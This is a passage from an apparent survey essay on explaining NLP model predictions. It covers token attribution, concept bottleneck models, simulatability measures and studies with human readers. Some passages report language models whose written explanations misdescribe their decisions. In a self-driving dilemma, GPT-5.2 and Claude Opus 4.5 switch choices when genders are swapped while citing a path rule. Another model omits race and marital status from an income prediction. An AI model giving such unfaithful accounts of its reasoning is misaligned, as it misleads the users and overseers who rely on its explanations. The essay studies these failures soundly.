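Many other attribution methods would have the same problem. If a method gives interchangeable words equal scores, and its scores add up to the change from the baseline, it has to split the 1 into two halves. Integrated gradients also does this when applied to smooth versions of these classifiers.

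Defenders of attribution can reply that it doesn't have to stop at one score per word. An interaction score measures what two words do together beyond what they do separately:

*I* = *v*(both) − *v*(funny) − *v*(moving) + *v*(none)

The interaction score is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 when both words are needed and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 when either is enough. A positive score means the words depend on each other, and a negative score means they duplicate each other. If each word instead adds 0.5 to the output, as in a third classifier, the interaction score is 0, though the Shapley values are again 0.5 and 0.5. The limit therefore applies to methods that give one number per token, not to attribution in general.

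Some methods that give each token one score do distinguish the original two classifiers. For example, deleting either word from the full text lowers the output by 1 if the classifier needs both words and by 0 if either is enough. But a classifier that labels every text positive also gets two zeros, so this method cannot distinguish it from the classifier for which either word is enough. A text of *d* words has 2^*d* subsets of words, and *d* such scores cannot in general capture how the classifier treats all of them.

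Interaction scores for combinations of words capture more than scores for single words, but there are so many that they are harder to read. A 200-word review has 19,900 pairs of words and more than 1.3 million groups of three. A sentence can pick out the one combination that matters. Interaction scores are also still tied to words in the text. They could show that "handsome" and "unfulfilling" affect each other, but not that one is praise and the other a complaint.

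### Reasons that no single word carries

Logical form includes "both" and "either", as well as exceptions and quantities. Someone might explain a label with "the review is negative because every compliment is followed by a complaint". "Every" describes the whole review, so a score for it can't be assigned to any one word.

Relations between parts of a text are especially important in natural language inference, where the label depends on how two sentences relate. *Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference* (Thorne, Christodoulopoulos and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the premise describes children smiling and waving at a camera, and the hypothesis is "The kids are frowning". Highlighting "smiling" and "frowning" shows the reader where to look, and a sentence can add that the kids are the same children and that nobody smiles and frowns at once.

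Thorne and colleagues adapted LIME to this task by running it once on the premise and once on the hypothesis, then compared the words it selected with the words people had highlighted. The F1 score was 53.7% for premises and 61.6% for hypotheses. Even a perfect match would only have reproduced two sets of words, without showing which word in the premise goes with which in the hypothesis. Thorne and colleagues conclude that explanations for this task should compare pairs of words, for instance by identifying synonyms.

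Sometimes the reason for a label is that something is missing. If the premise is "A dog is running" and the hypothesis is "A dog is running after a ball", the correct label is "neutral" because the premise doesn't mention a ball. Highlighting words in the premise can't show this, so Thorne and colleagues trained their method to follow e-SNLI's rule of leaving the premises of neutral pairs unhighlighted. But an unhighlighted premise is ambiguous, because a method might also highlight nothing when it finds nothing there that matters. A sentence can state what is missing, as Biran and McKeown's templates did for "missing evidence" in stock predictions.

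A sentence can also name a category. "The reviewer complains about the plot" fits both a review that calls the story slow and one that mentions looking at a watch for an hour. Token attribution would highlight different words in the two reviews, and the reader would have to work out what those words have in common.

#### Background knowledge

Other reasons depend on facts that the input does not contain. *Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning* (Marasović, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a picture of people at a restaurant table. The question is why one person is pointing at another, and the answer is that he is telling the waitress who ordered the pancakes. The written reason is that she is bringing food to the table and "doesn't know whose order is whose". Highlighting could mark the waitress, the plate and the pointing hand, but not the fact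 that she doesn't know who ordered what, which people infer from what they know about restaurants.

The example comes from Visual Commonsense Reasoning, a task introduced in *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018). A model has to answer a question about a picture and give a reason why the answer is true. About 38% of the questions are "why" or "how" questions.

Marasović and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write such reasons, and gave it information about the image from other models. One model detected objects, another identified the main activity and its participants, and a third guessed what people intended and what might have happened before and might happen after. Crowd workers then judged whether each reason supported the answer, given the image. On the restaurant-style questions, they accepted 53.1% of the reasons from a version that received no information about the image, 60.9% from the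 best version, which used the guesses about intentions and events, and 87.2% of the reasons written by people.

These results show that information about intentions helps a model write better reasons of this kind. They do not concern faithfulness, because the generator received the correct answer and had no prediction to explain.

#### Implied meaning

Abstraction matters most when a text implies something it doesn't state. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) uses the example "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women". None of its words is an insult, but most listeners would take it to imply that women are less qualified. Token attribution could give "women" or "lower" a high score, but neither word states the stereotype.

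Sap and colleagues collected 44,671 social media posts and had three crowd workers annotate each. The workers chose from fixed options for questions such as whether the post was offensive and whether the writer meant it to be. If the post targeted a social group, they named the group and wrote the implied stereotypes in short sentences. This produced about 34,000 different group-stereotype pairs.

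The researchers trained GPT and GPT-2 to produce these annotations from a post, writing the labels first and then the implied statement. The models predicted the labels fairly well, with F1 scores of about 80% for offensiveness. They were much worse at the implied statements, which were often generic stereotypes about the group that had little to do with the post. One post is a joke in which a teacher calls a Black pupil a disgrace to his race for missing the bin with a paper ball. Annotators identified the stereotype that Black people are good at basketball, but the model produced a general insult using the word "trash", which appears in the post.

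The models tended to get the stereotype right when it shared words with the post, so they did worst where an abstract explanation would have been most useful. Language models have since improved a great deal, and a current one would probably identify the basketball stereotype. But even the human annotators only stated what a post implies. A classifier could label the sentence about hiring offensive because the word "women" often appeared in offensive posts in its training data. The annotators' explanation would then justify the label well but misdescribe how the classifier reached it.

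### Longer highlights, broader claims and better prose

Abstraction is easily confused with other qualities, such as granularity, the size of the pieces an explanation refers to. A sentence attribution gives each sentence of a review an importance score, so it is coarser than a token attribution, but it still scores pieces of the input. If "funny" and "moving" in the two-classifier example were whole sentences, their scores would still be 0.5 each.

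Scoring whole sentences instead of tokens can still have advantages. Zafar and colleagues compared token and sentence attributions for film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles, using four language models trained as classifiers. In one test, they trained the same model twice from different random starting weights and compared the top-scoring quarter of the tokens or sentences, since two models that make the same predictions should ideally have similar explanations. With BERT, the top sentences were identical for 53% of the film reviews, while the top tokens were never identical.

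A second test compared the trained model with one whose weights had been partly randomised, where a good method should give different results. The top sentences had no overlap in 49% of reviews, compared with 8% for tokens. Across all 12 combinations of model and dataset, sentences did better in 8 on the first test and in 10 on the second. (With integrated gradients instead of SHAP, they did worse on the second.)

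The percentages for BERT partly reflect how few sentences a review has. In a review of eight sentences, the top quarter is two, and two such pairs can share only none, one or both. Complete agreement and complete disagreement are therefore both much more likely than with hundreds of tokens.

Sentence scores also varied less when Zafar and colleagues ran SHAP ten times on the same text. SHAP's results vary because it samples subsets of the tokens. An exact calculation needs the classifier's output for every subset, which is impractical even for about 30 tokens. There are far fewer subsets to sample when whole sentences are removed instead of single tokens. When the researchers instead calculated token scores and added them up for each sentence, the sentence scores often varied more than the token scores, so the stability seems to come from estimating fewer scores.

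They also asked crowd workers to label film reviews as positive or negative and Wikipedia articles as promotional or neutral. Some saw plain text, and others saw about 10% of it highlighted, either as single words or as whole sentences. The table gives the share of texts they labelled correctly:

| Highlighting | Film reviews | Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 62% |
| Words | 80% | 61% |
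| Sentences | 84% | 65% |

Zafar and colleagues' statistical tests do not support their claim that sentence highlights are significantly better than word highlights. After correction for multiple comparisons, a *p*-value had to be below 0.017 to count as significant, but the difference between word and sentence highlights had a *p*-value of 0.03 for film reviews and 0.10 for Wikipedia articles. For film reviews, people did best with no highlights.

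The workers were also trying to name the correct label rather than the one the model predicted. Zafar and colleagues argue that this made little difference because the models were nearly always right. But for the same reason, the experiment could not show whether highlights help people recognise when a model is about to make a mistake.

Abstraction is also different from generality. Averaging the importance of "drama" over 10,000 reviews gives a fact about the whole model, but that fact is still just a word with a number. "The praise outweighs the complaint" is abstract, even though it may be true of only one review.

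Fluency does not make an explanation abstract. The sentence "The words *handsome* and *drama* were most important" is no more abstract than colouring the two words, and it is less abstract than the note "praise > complaint", which is barely English. Fluent sentences can also be convincing without fitting the input. Marasović and colleagues had raters judge reasons from a version of GPT-2 that had no information about the image. The raters accepted 70.6% of the reasons when they ignored the image and 53.1% when they considered it.

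### Abstraction without sentences

If abstraction consists of concepts, relations and rules, an explanation can be abstract without being prose. *SELFEXPLAIN* (Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) presents a partial example, a text classifier that explains its predictions with two sets of phrases, one from the input and one from the training data.

The system uses grammar to split the input into phrases such as "the good soup", and scores each phrase by the estimated drop in the predicted label's probability when that phrase is removed. It also represents the whole input as a list of numbers and retrieves the training-data phrases with the most similar lists. For a review that "suffers from the lack of a compelling or comprehensible narrative", it selected "comprehensible" and "the lack of" from the input, and "empty theatres" and "tumble weed" from the training data.

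Rajagopal and colleagues call all of these phrases concepts. By the definition used here, the phrases from the input are only larger pieces of text. "Empty theatres" is closer to a concept because it does not occur in the review and suggests a category, perhaps "films nobody wants to see". But the system doesn't name the category, and readers might guess different ones. For another negative review, about a film that seemed to last for days, the system retrieved "exploitation piece" and "heart attack", and most people would have to guess what category those phrases suggest.

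The design did not reduce accuracy. On a set of film reviews, accuracy rose slightly, from 94.8% to 95.1% for one model and from 93.4% to 94.6% for another. Fourteen computer science students found the explanations easier to understand than those of two older methods and better as justifications. This is evidence of plausibility. In a very small test with 16 examples, three judges were on average 22% better at predicting the model's output when they saw the explanations.

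Rajagopal and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to label reviews from the explanations alone. It labelled 84% of reviews correctly from the input phrases and 93% from the training-data phrases, compared with 90% from the full text. They take this as evidence that the phrases are sufficient to account for the prediction. But phrases that identify a review's label better than the review itself may simply reveal the label. The system retrieves them after processing the whole review, so they can reflect its prediction without having contributed to it. The main part of the network computes the label from its representation of the whole text, and the retrieved phrases feed a separate prediction. Training pushes both predictions towards the correct label, and they agreed on all of these film reviews.

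A concept bottleneck model is a network that estimates a few readable features, called concepts, and passes only those to a simple model, such as logistic regression, so the label depends on the concepts. According to Calderon and Reichart, people can annotate the features by hand, experts can define them and have a language model extract them, or a program can discover them automatically.

Suppose a bottleneck model for film reviews has two concepts, "praise for how the film looks" and "disappointment". For "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", the neural network might give the first a value of 0.9 and the second 0.8. If their weights are +2.4 and −0.8, the raw score for "positive" is

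2.4 · 0.9 − 0.8 · 0.8 = 2.16 − 0.64 = 1.52

Logistic regression turns this into a probability of 1 / (1 + *e*^(−1.52)), or about 0.82. The values are invented to match the earlier example. The two contributions show exactly how much praise outweighs disappointment, without a written sentence. The weights also describe the model as a whole, because they are the same for every review. Neither the contributions nor the weights explain how the neural network arrived at 0.9 and 0.8.

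Calderon and Reichart think concept-based methods would suit people who are not experts in language models, but they found that such methods account for only about 2% of the papers in their survey.

### Ranking explanations by abstraction

The ranking by Madsen and colleagues also covers explanations of a label and of the whole model. It runs roughly from the least to the most abstract:

| What it explains | Type of explanation | What the reader learns |
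|---|---|---|
| One prediction | Input features | Which tokens mattered most |
| | Adversarial examples | What would break the prediction |
| | Influential examples | Which training examples affected it |
| | Counterfactuals | What the model considers a valid opposite example |
| | Natural language | A reason in a sentence |
| One label | Concepts | Which concepts, such as film genre, explain the label |
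| The whole model | Vocabulary | How the model relates words to each other |
| | Ensemble | Which examples are representative of the model |
| | Linguistic information | What the model uses of, for instance, grammar |
| | Rules | Which general rules summarise part of its behaviour |

Natural language ranks below concepts and rules, even though a sentence can contain both. The ranking partly reflects how much an explanation covers, since it puts explanations of a single prediction below explanations of a label or of the whole model.

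Madsen and colleagues stress that the order is only an approximation. They note that explanations of a whole model are not always more abstract than explanations of one prediction, giving a printout of all the weights as the exception. Their table also leaves out some types of explanation, such as the readable intermediate steps that some models produce before they answer.

The ranking also applies to types of explanation, not individual examples. A template sentence that only lists the two highest-scoring words still counts as natural language. "Reviews that contain *drama* are positive" is a rule, but it refers only to a word in the review.

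In the same table, Madsen and colleagues sort methods by how much information about the model they use. CAGE, their example of a post-hoc method for natural language, is in the column for the least information. If its explanations are unfaithful, this may be because they are abstract or because the generator had so little information about the model. We cannot separate these two causes from the table alone.

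### What a concept word refers to in the model

An explanation that uses a concept word such as "praise" can be misread, because readers already have their own idea of praise and the model may use a different concept or none. A word taken from the input, such as "handsome", does not have this problem because readers can find it in the review.

In the bottleneck model, the value of 0.9 comes from a network trained to recognise praise for a film's looks. If such praise usually contained the word "beautiful" in the training data, the network may have learned to detect little more than that word. It could then give a high value to "a beautiful opportunity wasted". The explanation would be that praise outweighed disappointment, and the arithmetic would be correct, but the reader would wrongly believe that the review praised the film's looks. The mistake would be hard to notice because the network's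 values would match the reader's judgement on most reviews.

An ordinary classifier has no feature labelled "praise". It may represent praise somewhere among its internal numbers, or it may respond to many separate words that share nothing in the model except their effect on the label. Researchers can look for a concept by training a second classifier to detect it from those internal numbers, a method called probing. Calderon and Reichart warn that a successful probe shows only that the model encodes a property, not that it uses the property to make predictions. To test whether the model uses praise, researchers have to change how much praise a review contains, keep everything else the same, and see whether the prediction changes.

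## Whether an explanation helps predict the model

A reader can test an explanation by imagining a change to the input and predicting the model's new label. Someone who reads that the praise in the suspense drama review outweighed the complaint should expect a different label if the praise is removed. If the label stays the same, the explanation was misleading.

Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's output when given its explanation. Researchers can measure it without looking inside the model, and the same test works whether the explanation consists of word scores or sentences. The observer predicts the output either for the explained input or for a changed version of it, called a counterfactual input.

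### Predicting the output on the same input

The test on the same input is too easy because an explanation can reveal the label without telling the reader anything else. A reader who sees "the praise outweighs the complaint" will guess "positive", and would make the same guess from "The label is positive because today is Tuesday". This problem is called label leakage, and it also affects the wording of e-SNLI's explanations.

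Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a measure that allows for leakage, and also for outputs that are easy to guess without any explanation. For each example *i*, they check whether an observer predicts the model's output in three situations:

- *aᵢ* is 1 if the observer is right after seeing the input and the explanation, and 0 otherwise.
- *bᵢ* is 1 if the observer is right after seeing only the input.
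- *kᵢ* is 1 if the observer is right after seeing only the explanation, which means that the explanation leaks the label.

They then split the examples into *n*₁ that leak and *n*₀ that do not, and calculate how much the explanation helps in each group:

LAS₁ = (1/*n*₁) Σ (*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*), over the examples with *kᵢ* = 1

LAS₀ = (1/*n*₀) Σ (*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*), over the examples with *kᵢ* = 0

LAS = ½ · (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

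Suppose that 80 out of 100 explanations leak the label, and the observer does as follows:

| | 80 leaking | 20 non-leaking |
|---|---|---|
| Right from the input alone | 60 | 12 |
| Right from the input and the explanation | 80 | 10 |
| Average difference | +0.25 | −0.10 |

The observer is right 90 times out of 100 with the explanations and 72 times without them, a raw gain of 18 percentage points. The adjusted score is lower, at ½ · (0.25 − 0.10) = 0.075, or 7.5 points, because the explanations that did not leak made the observer slightly less accurate.

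Hase and colleagues used a T5 language model as the observer. They trained it on the outputs of the model it had to predict, randomly hiding either the input or the explanation so that it learned to use each on its own. Using this observer, they estimated that about 85% of the human explanations for CommonsenseQA and 97% of those in e-SNLI leak the label. They don't consider this a fault, since a good reason for an answer usually indicates what the answer is.

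The adjustment changed which system scored best. On CommonsenseQA, one system gave its answer and then explained it, as in the designs of Camburu and Narang. The observer predicted 92.3% of its answers, compared with 90.1% of answers that people had given and explained. But the adjusted score was −1.3 for the system and +14.7 for people. Another system, much like NILE, wrote an explanation for every option before choosing an answer. The observer predicted only 88.5% of its answers, but the system's adjusted score was +10.3.

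Crowd workers also rated the explanations on a five-point scale, but their ratings did not follow the adjusted score. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the label, so an explanation may seem plausible partly because its conclusion is obvious.

However, the adjustment is incomplete. In the leaking group, the observer can get the label from the explanation, so the difference mostly counts the examples where the input alone was not enough. The +0.25 in the table could come entirely from leakage. The two groups also have equal weight regardless of size, so when 97% of explanations leak, the other 3% determine half the score, which makes it imprecise. On e-SNLI, the system that explained every option scored 6.7, with a margin of error of 4.5.

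### Predicting the output on a counterfactual input

Leakage matters much less if the observer has to predict the output for a different input, because the first label does not reveal the second. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. An observer would expect it to say that penguins can fly. If it says they can't, its answer is correct, but its explanation has misled the observer about how it answers such questions.

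This example comes from Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, who measured two properties of an explanation. A language model first generates new questions related to the explanation. A reader then decides whether the original question, answer and explanation together imply an answer to each new question, and the researchers discard the questions for which they imply nothing. If *C* is the set of remaining questions, *h*(*x*′) the answer that the reader expects and *f*(*x*′) the model's actual answer, then

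precision = (1/|*C*|) Σ **1**[*h*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*′)]

where **1**[…] is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. For instance, if the explanation implies an answer to four of five new questions, and the model gives the implied answer to three of those four, its precision is 0.75.

Generality is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of questions in *C*, measured for example by the words they share. "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it has implications for a wider range of questions. Abstract explanations could be particularly general. For example, a reader can apply a rule about birds to a question about penguins, but can't learn anything about penguins from a high score for the word "eagles".

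Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two classification tasks: answering yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, and picking which of two replies to an online post people had preferred. Precision was between 77% and 84% on the questions, with people reading the explanations, and between 85% and 93% on the replies, with GPT-4 reading them. Writing the explanation before the answer rather than after it made no clear difference, although only an explanation written before the answer can influence it.

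One of GPT-4's explanations was convincing but imprecise. When asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, the model answered "yes" and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people seldom eat pork. When the researchers asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, the model answered "no".

To see whether such cases were typical, Chen and colleagues had people rate how plausible the explanations were. Two models each wrote two explanations per question, one before answering and one after. Among the four explanations for the same question, the correlation between plausibility and precision was only 0.01 to 0.02, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. The raters' scores correlated with each other at about 0.39, so disagreement among raters cannot account for the weak correlation. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to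 write explanations people approve of may not make the explanations more predictive.

Precision was also almost unrelated to generality (correlations between −0.01 and 0.05), so more general explanations were no less reliable than narrow ones. This is some evidence against the view that abstraction makes explanations less accurate, but generality measures how varied the implied questions are, which is not quite the same as how abstract the wording is.

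These figures do not measure how much the explanations contributed. A reader who knew only the original question and answer might also predict many of the new answers, and guessing gets half of them right when there are two options. Chen and colleagues did check that the content of an explanation mattered by making a model defend the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. But a defence of the rejected answer is likely to mislead readers, so we still don't know how well they would do with no explanation.

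### Measuring what the explanation adds

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, included that comparison. A second language model, the predictor, sees a question, the first model's answer and a counterfactual question, and predicts the first model's answer to the counterfactual. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. Because there is less room for improvement when the predictor is already accurate, the researchers divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

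normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.86, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30, so the predictor made 30% fewer errors with the explanations. A rise from 0.60 to 0.66 is a gain of only 0.06 / 0.40 = 0.15. A negative gain means the predictor did worse with the explanations.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models on seven classification tasks. In six of them, the model read a description of a person generated from a table of data and predicted, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave. The seventh consisted of dilemmas about self-driving cars. For the six tasks based on tables, the counterfactuals were other people in the same dataset who differed from the original person in at most two features, such as age and chest pain. Each task had 1,000 pairs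 of a question and a counterfactual. Five language models acted as predictors, and the researchers averaged their results.

Every model's explanations helped on average, with normalised gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. The table gives some of the results in per cent:

| Model explained | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 |
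| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4 | 81.2 | 36.5 |

Gemma 3 4B had the highest gain, although it is a small model that got only about 53% of the labels right across the six tasks that have a correct answer. A model can therefore be bad at a task and still explain its answers in a way that makes them predictable. Gains rose steadily with size among the Qwen models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but the commercial models showed no such trend.

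The gain depended more on the task than on the model. Averaged over all 18 models, it was 42.8% for predicting diabetes and 6.0% for the self-driving car dilemmas. Several small models had negative gains on the dilemmas, and Gemma 3 12B's was −30.4%.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. Between roughly 5% and 15% of explanations met this definition, depending on the model. The highest rate was 15.1%, for Qwen 3 0.6B, and GPT-5.2's was 7.7%. The definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right without the explanation, so these figures probably include some cases that were hard to predict anyway.

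In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to decide what a car with failed brakes should do. The car could continue into a concrete barrier and kill the four men in the car, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. The men and women had matching occupations. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier and explained that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, which again killed the men. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch.

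A reader who believed either explanation would have expected the car to continue again. But each model answered each version only once, so the result doesn't establish that the models were deciding by gender. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing arbitrarily because the question required an answer, and such choices can change from one run to the next. Mayne and colleagues estimated the overall effect of this randomness for two models by asking them the questions repeatedly. A predictor that always named the model's most common answer would have reached a gain of 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were about 35% for both, so most of the shortfall had other causes.

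Explanations may omit features that affected the prediction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman in an executive job earned more than $50,000 a year. It gave her occupation as the main reason and mentioned neither race nor marital status. For a Black, divorced woman who was otherwise the same, it predicted that she earned less. Two features changed at once, so the pair does not show which of them mattered. Across the income task, however, none of the five predictors was more likely to be wrong when race, sex or age changed than when they stayed the same. All five were more likely to be wrong when education or occupation changed, which suggests that the models had more trouble explaining how they used complicated job-related features than sensitive ones.

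### Comparing word scores, sentences and chains of thought

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared types of explanation, whereas Mayne and colleagues compared models. The task was wider than classification. Three language models read Wikipedia passages and answered questions about them, either in a few words from the passage or with "NA" if the passage contained no answer. Hong and Roth made 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same passage. GPT-5 mini then predicted a model's answer to the second question from its answer to the first, with or without an explanation of the first answer.

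Some of the explanations came from an attribution method that scores sentences and words by changing the passage and measuring how the probability of the model's answer changes. A fixed template turned the result into text, such as "The most important token for the model's prediction is 'Arthur'." Another version quoted the highest-scoring sentence, and a third quoted both the sentence and the top word. In a fourth version, a language model rewrote the selected evidence as one fluent sentence. The models being explained also wrote explanations after their answers and chains of thought before them. The table shows how many percentage points each type added to the share of answers that GPT-5 mini predicted exactly:

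| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Fluent rewriting of the top evidence | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Written by the model after answering | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Top sentence and top word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Top sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Chain of thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

An explanation can help the predictor by supplying facts from the passage, so the quoted sentences and the chains of thought may reveal less about how the models work than they first seem to. Hong and Roth write that the predictor sees the passage, but the prompts they print contain only the two questions, the first answer and the explanation. If those prompts are complete, a quoted sentence gives the predictor part of a passage it otherwise can't see.

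One of their examples fits this reading. GPT-5 mini was asked to predict how a model would answer a question about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and it first guessed 1890. A predictor with access to the passage would be unlikely to guess that, because according to the chain of thought, the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, founded in 1263. After reading the chain of thought, GPT-5 mini correctly predicted that the model would answer "NA".

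The facts might also explain why fluent rewriting removed most of the benefit. For a question about who patented an engine in 1805, the quoted sentence also mentioned an invention from 1804. The rewritten version kept the patent and left out the earlier invention, which a second question could well have been about. The single word "Arthur" added nothing to the model's answer, "Arthur Woolf".

Quoting randomly chosen sentences can separate the benefit of seeing part of the passage from the benefit of knowing which sentence mattered to the model. Hong and Roth did this for Llama and found a gain of 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the top-scoring sentence. Seeing part of the passage therefore accounts for roughly a quarter of the gain. The rest depends on which sentence the method chose, but it may not reflect knowledge about Llama, because the sentence that mattered most for one answer may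 just be unusually informative or relevant to both questions.

The size of the gain also depended heavily on the predictor. With DeepSeek-R1 in place of GPT-5 mini, the top sentence added only 3.9 points for Llama, while the chain of thought still added 17.9. Oddly, with GPT-5 mini, adding the top word to the quoted sentence nearly halved the gain for Llama. The extra word removes no information, so the drop probably comes from GPT-5 mini's sensitivity to the wording.

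For chains of thought, Hong and Roth tried a different check. They gave the predictor one model's chain of thought and had it predict another model's answers. The fairest comparison keeps the model being predicted the same, because some models are easier to predict than others:

| Model to predict | Its own chain of thought | Chains of thought from the other two models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | +24.0 | +19.0 and +22.8 |
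| Mistral 7B | +18.4 | +16.3 and +17.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +22.3 | +20.1 and +21.8 |

On average, a model's own chain of thought was only 1 to 3 points better than another model's. Most of the gain therefore came from information that any competent model could have written down about the passage and the questions.

Hong and Roth also ran an experiment in which the predictor certainly had the passage. They trained a small model to imitate each larger model's answers, with or without the explanations added to the training text. Training on sentence attributions changed the small model's success rate by between −1.0 and +0.2 points, while training on chains of thought raised it by 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral. This is a different test, since the small model saw explanations only during training. Still, it gives little reason to think that the quoted sentences conveyed much about how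 the models answer.

The large advantage of chains of thought does not hold generally either. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between explanations written before and after the answer. Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen models' ordinary explanations helped predictors more than the models' private reasoning did. The private reasoning averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so the relevant part of the reasoning may have been hard to find. The chains of thought in Hong and Roth's experiment were only about 30 to 35 words long.

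### The choice of counterfactuals

Simulatability scores also depend on which new inputs the researchers choose. Suppose a classifier labels every review containing "drama" positive, but the explanation for one of these labels is that the review's praise outweighs its complaint. If researchers replace "suspense" with "crime", a reader who believes the explanation will correctly expect the label to stay positive. If they replace "handsome" with "ugly", the reader will wrongly expect it to become negative. With nine changes of the first kind and one of the second, this false explanation would have a precision of 90%.

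Comparing the result with predictions made without the explanation partly corrects this. Readers who hadn't seen the explanation would also expect the nine harmless changes to make no difference, so those changes would not add to the explanation's measured benefit. The comparison is still uninformative if the test contains few changes that would expose a false explanation.

Chen and colleagues generated questions to fit each explanation and kept only those it implied an answer to. They discarded about 41% of the yes-or-no questions. An explanation that implies very little can still have high precision, because the questions it doesn't help with aren't counted. Mayne and colleagues instead used people from real datasets, whether or not the explanation mentioned the features that differed. They object to changing one feature at a time because this can create impossible cases, such as a patient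 in her thirties who went through menopause at 40 or later.

Counterfactuals can also be too far from the original. Mayne and colleagues cite a model that concludes from typical weights that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. If the next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a reader may understand that reasoning perfectly and still not know what weight the model would assign to the bill. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) likewise suggests that the method suits tasks that depend on skill better than those that depend on knowledge.

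In an additional experiment with Qwen 3 32B, Mayne and colleagues allowed counterfactuals to differ in up to one, three or five features, and the normalised gain fell as this limit rose. Their main results allowed at most two differences, so they show how well explanations predict answers to very similar questions. Gains were also small when they used a language model to vary questions about social stereotypes, at 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B and 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B. That test changed both the subject and the way of making counterfactuals, so either could explain the small gains.

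The questions in each of Hong and Roth's pairs are even less related, because the second is just another question about the same passage. In one pair, the first question is what the Islamic State proclaimed itself in 2015, and the second is what type of group it is. Even a perfect explanation of how a model answered the first would be little help in predicting how it will answer the second.

### Language models in place of readers

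Apart from the yes-or-no questions in Chen and colleagues' study, all the main results above come from language models acting as readers. Critics can object that these simulated readers make explanations look more useful than they are to people. A language model processes every word of a long explanation, while a person may get tired or bored. If researchers train the model on explanations and their labels, as Hase and colleagues did, it may also learn patterns in the wording that people would not notice.

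Hase and two colleagues tested their observer, a T5 model, by taking its place for 600 examples. They mostly agreed with it about which explanations leaked the label, but much less about which ones helped. Of 159 explanations that had helped the model, 50 helped the person, 104 made no difference and 5 made the person's prediction worse. The examples were not a random sample, so these proportions may not hold in general, but many explanations that helped the model clearly did not help people. Often the person could already predict the output from the input alone.

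Chen and colleagues report more favorable results for simulated readers. On the yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 agreed with people about as closely as people agreed with each other (0.49 and 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-3.5's agreement with people was only 0.34. This shows that a good language model can draw roughly the same conclusions from an explanation as a person, but not that the explanation improves both readers' predictions by the same amount.

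The improvement depends on what the reader would have predicted without the explanation. Mayne and colleagues found that their predictors expected too many changes. When a model's answer to the counterfactual was the same as its original answer, the predictors wrongly expected a different one 17% to 39% of the time without the explanation and 12% to 20% with it. Any sensible argument for the original answer may therefore produce part of the gain by making the predictor less inclined to expect a change. Indeed, explanations borrowed from other models that had given the same answer preserved most of the gain.

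The two predictors that were initially most accurate, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, improved by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 to 12 for the other three. These gains are roughly 23% of the possible improvement for the first two and 33% to 36% for the others. A person who already has a good sense of how the model behaves might gain even less, and a careless reader might gain nothing. Only experiments with people can measure these effects.

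## What studies with human readers show

In experiments, participants may rate an explanation, use it to predict the model's output, or use it to help them do the model's task themselves. An explanation can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

### Rating explanations

Ratings measure how plausible people find an explanation, and they are the easiest human evidence to collect. Researchers often take them as a sign that an explanation helps people understand the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this by having undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics rate explanations and then use them. Each participant saw a classifier's label for a film review and an explanation of that label. They rated from 1 to 7 how well the explanation showed why the classifier had chosen the label, then predicted its label for an altered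 version of the review.

There was no evidence that people predicted more accurately after explanations they rated highly. Across 640 answers, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval), a range too wide to rule out a useful relationship. These explanations were word scores, rules and examples rather than sentences. Chen and colleagues did study sentences, and similarly found a near-zero correlation between plausibility and precision.

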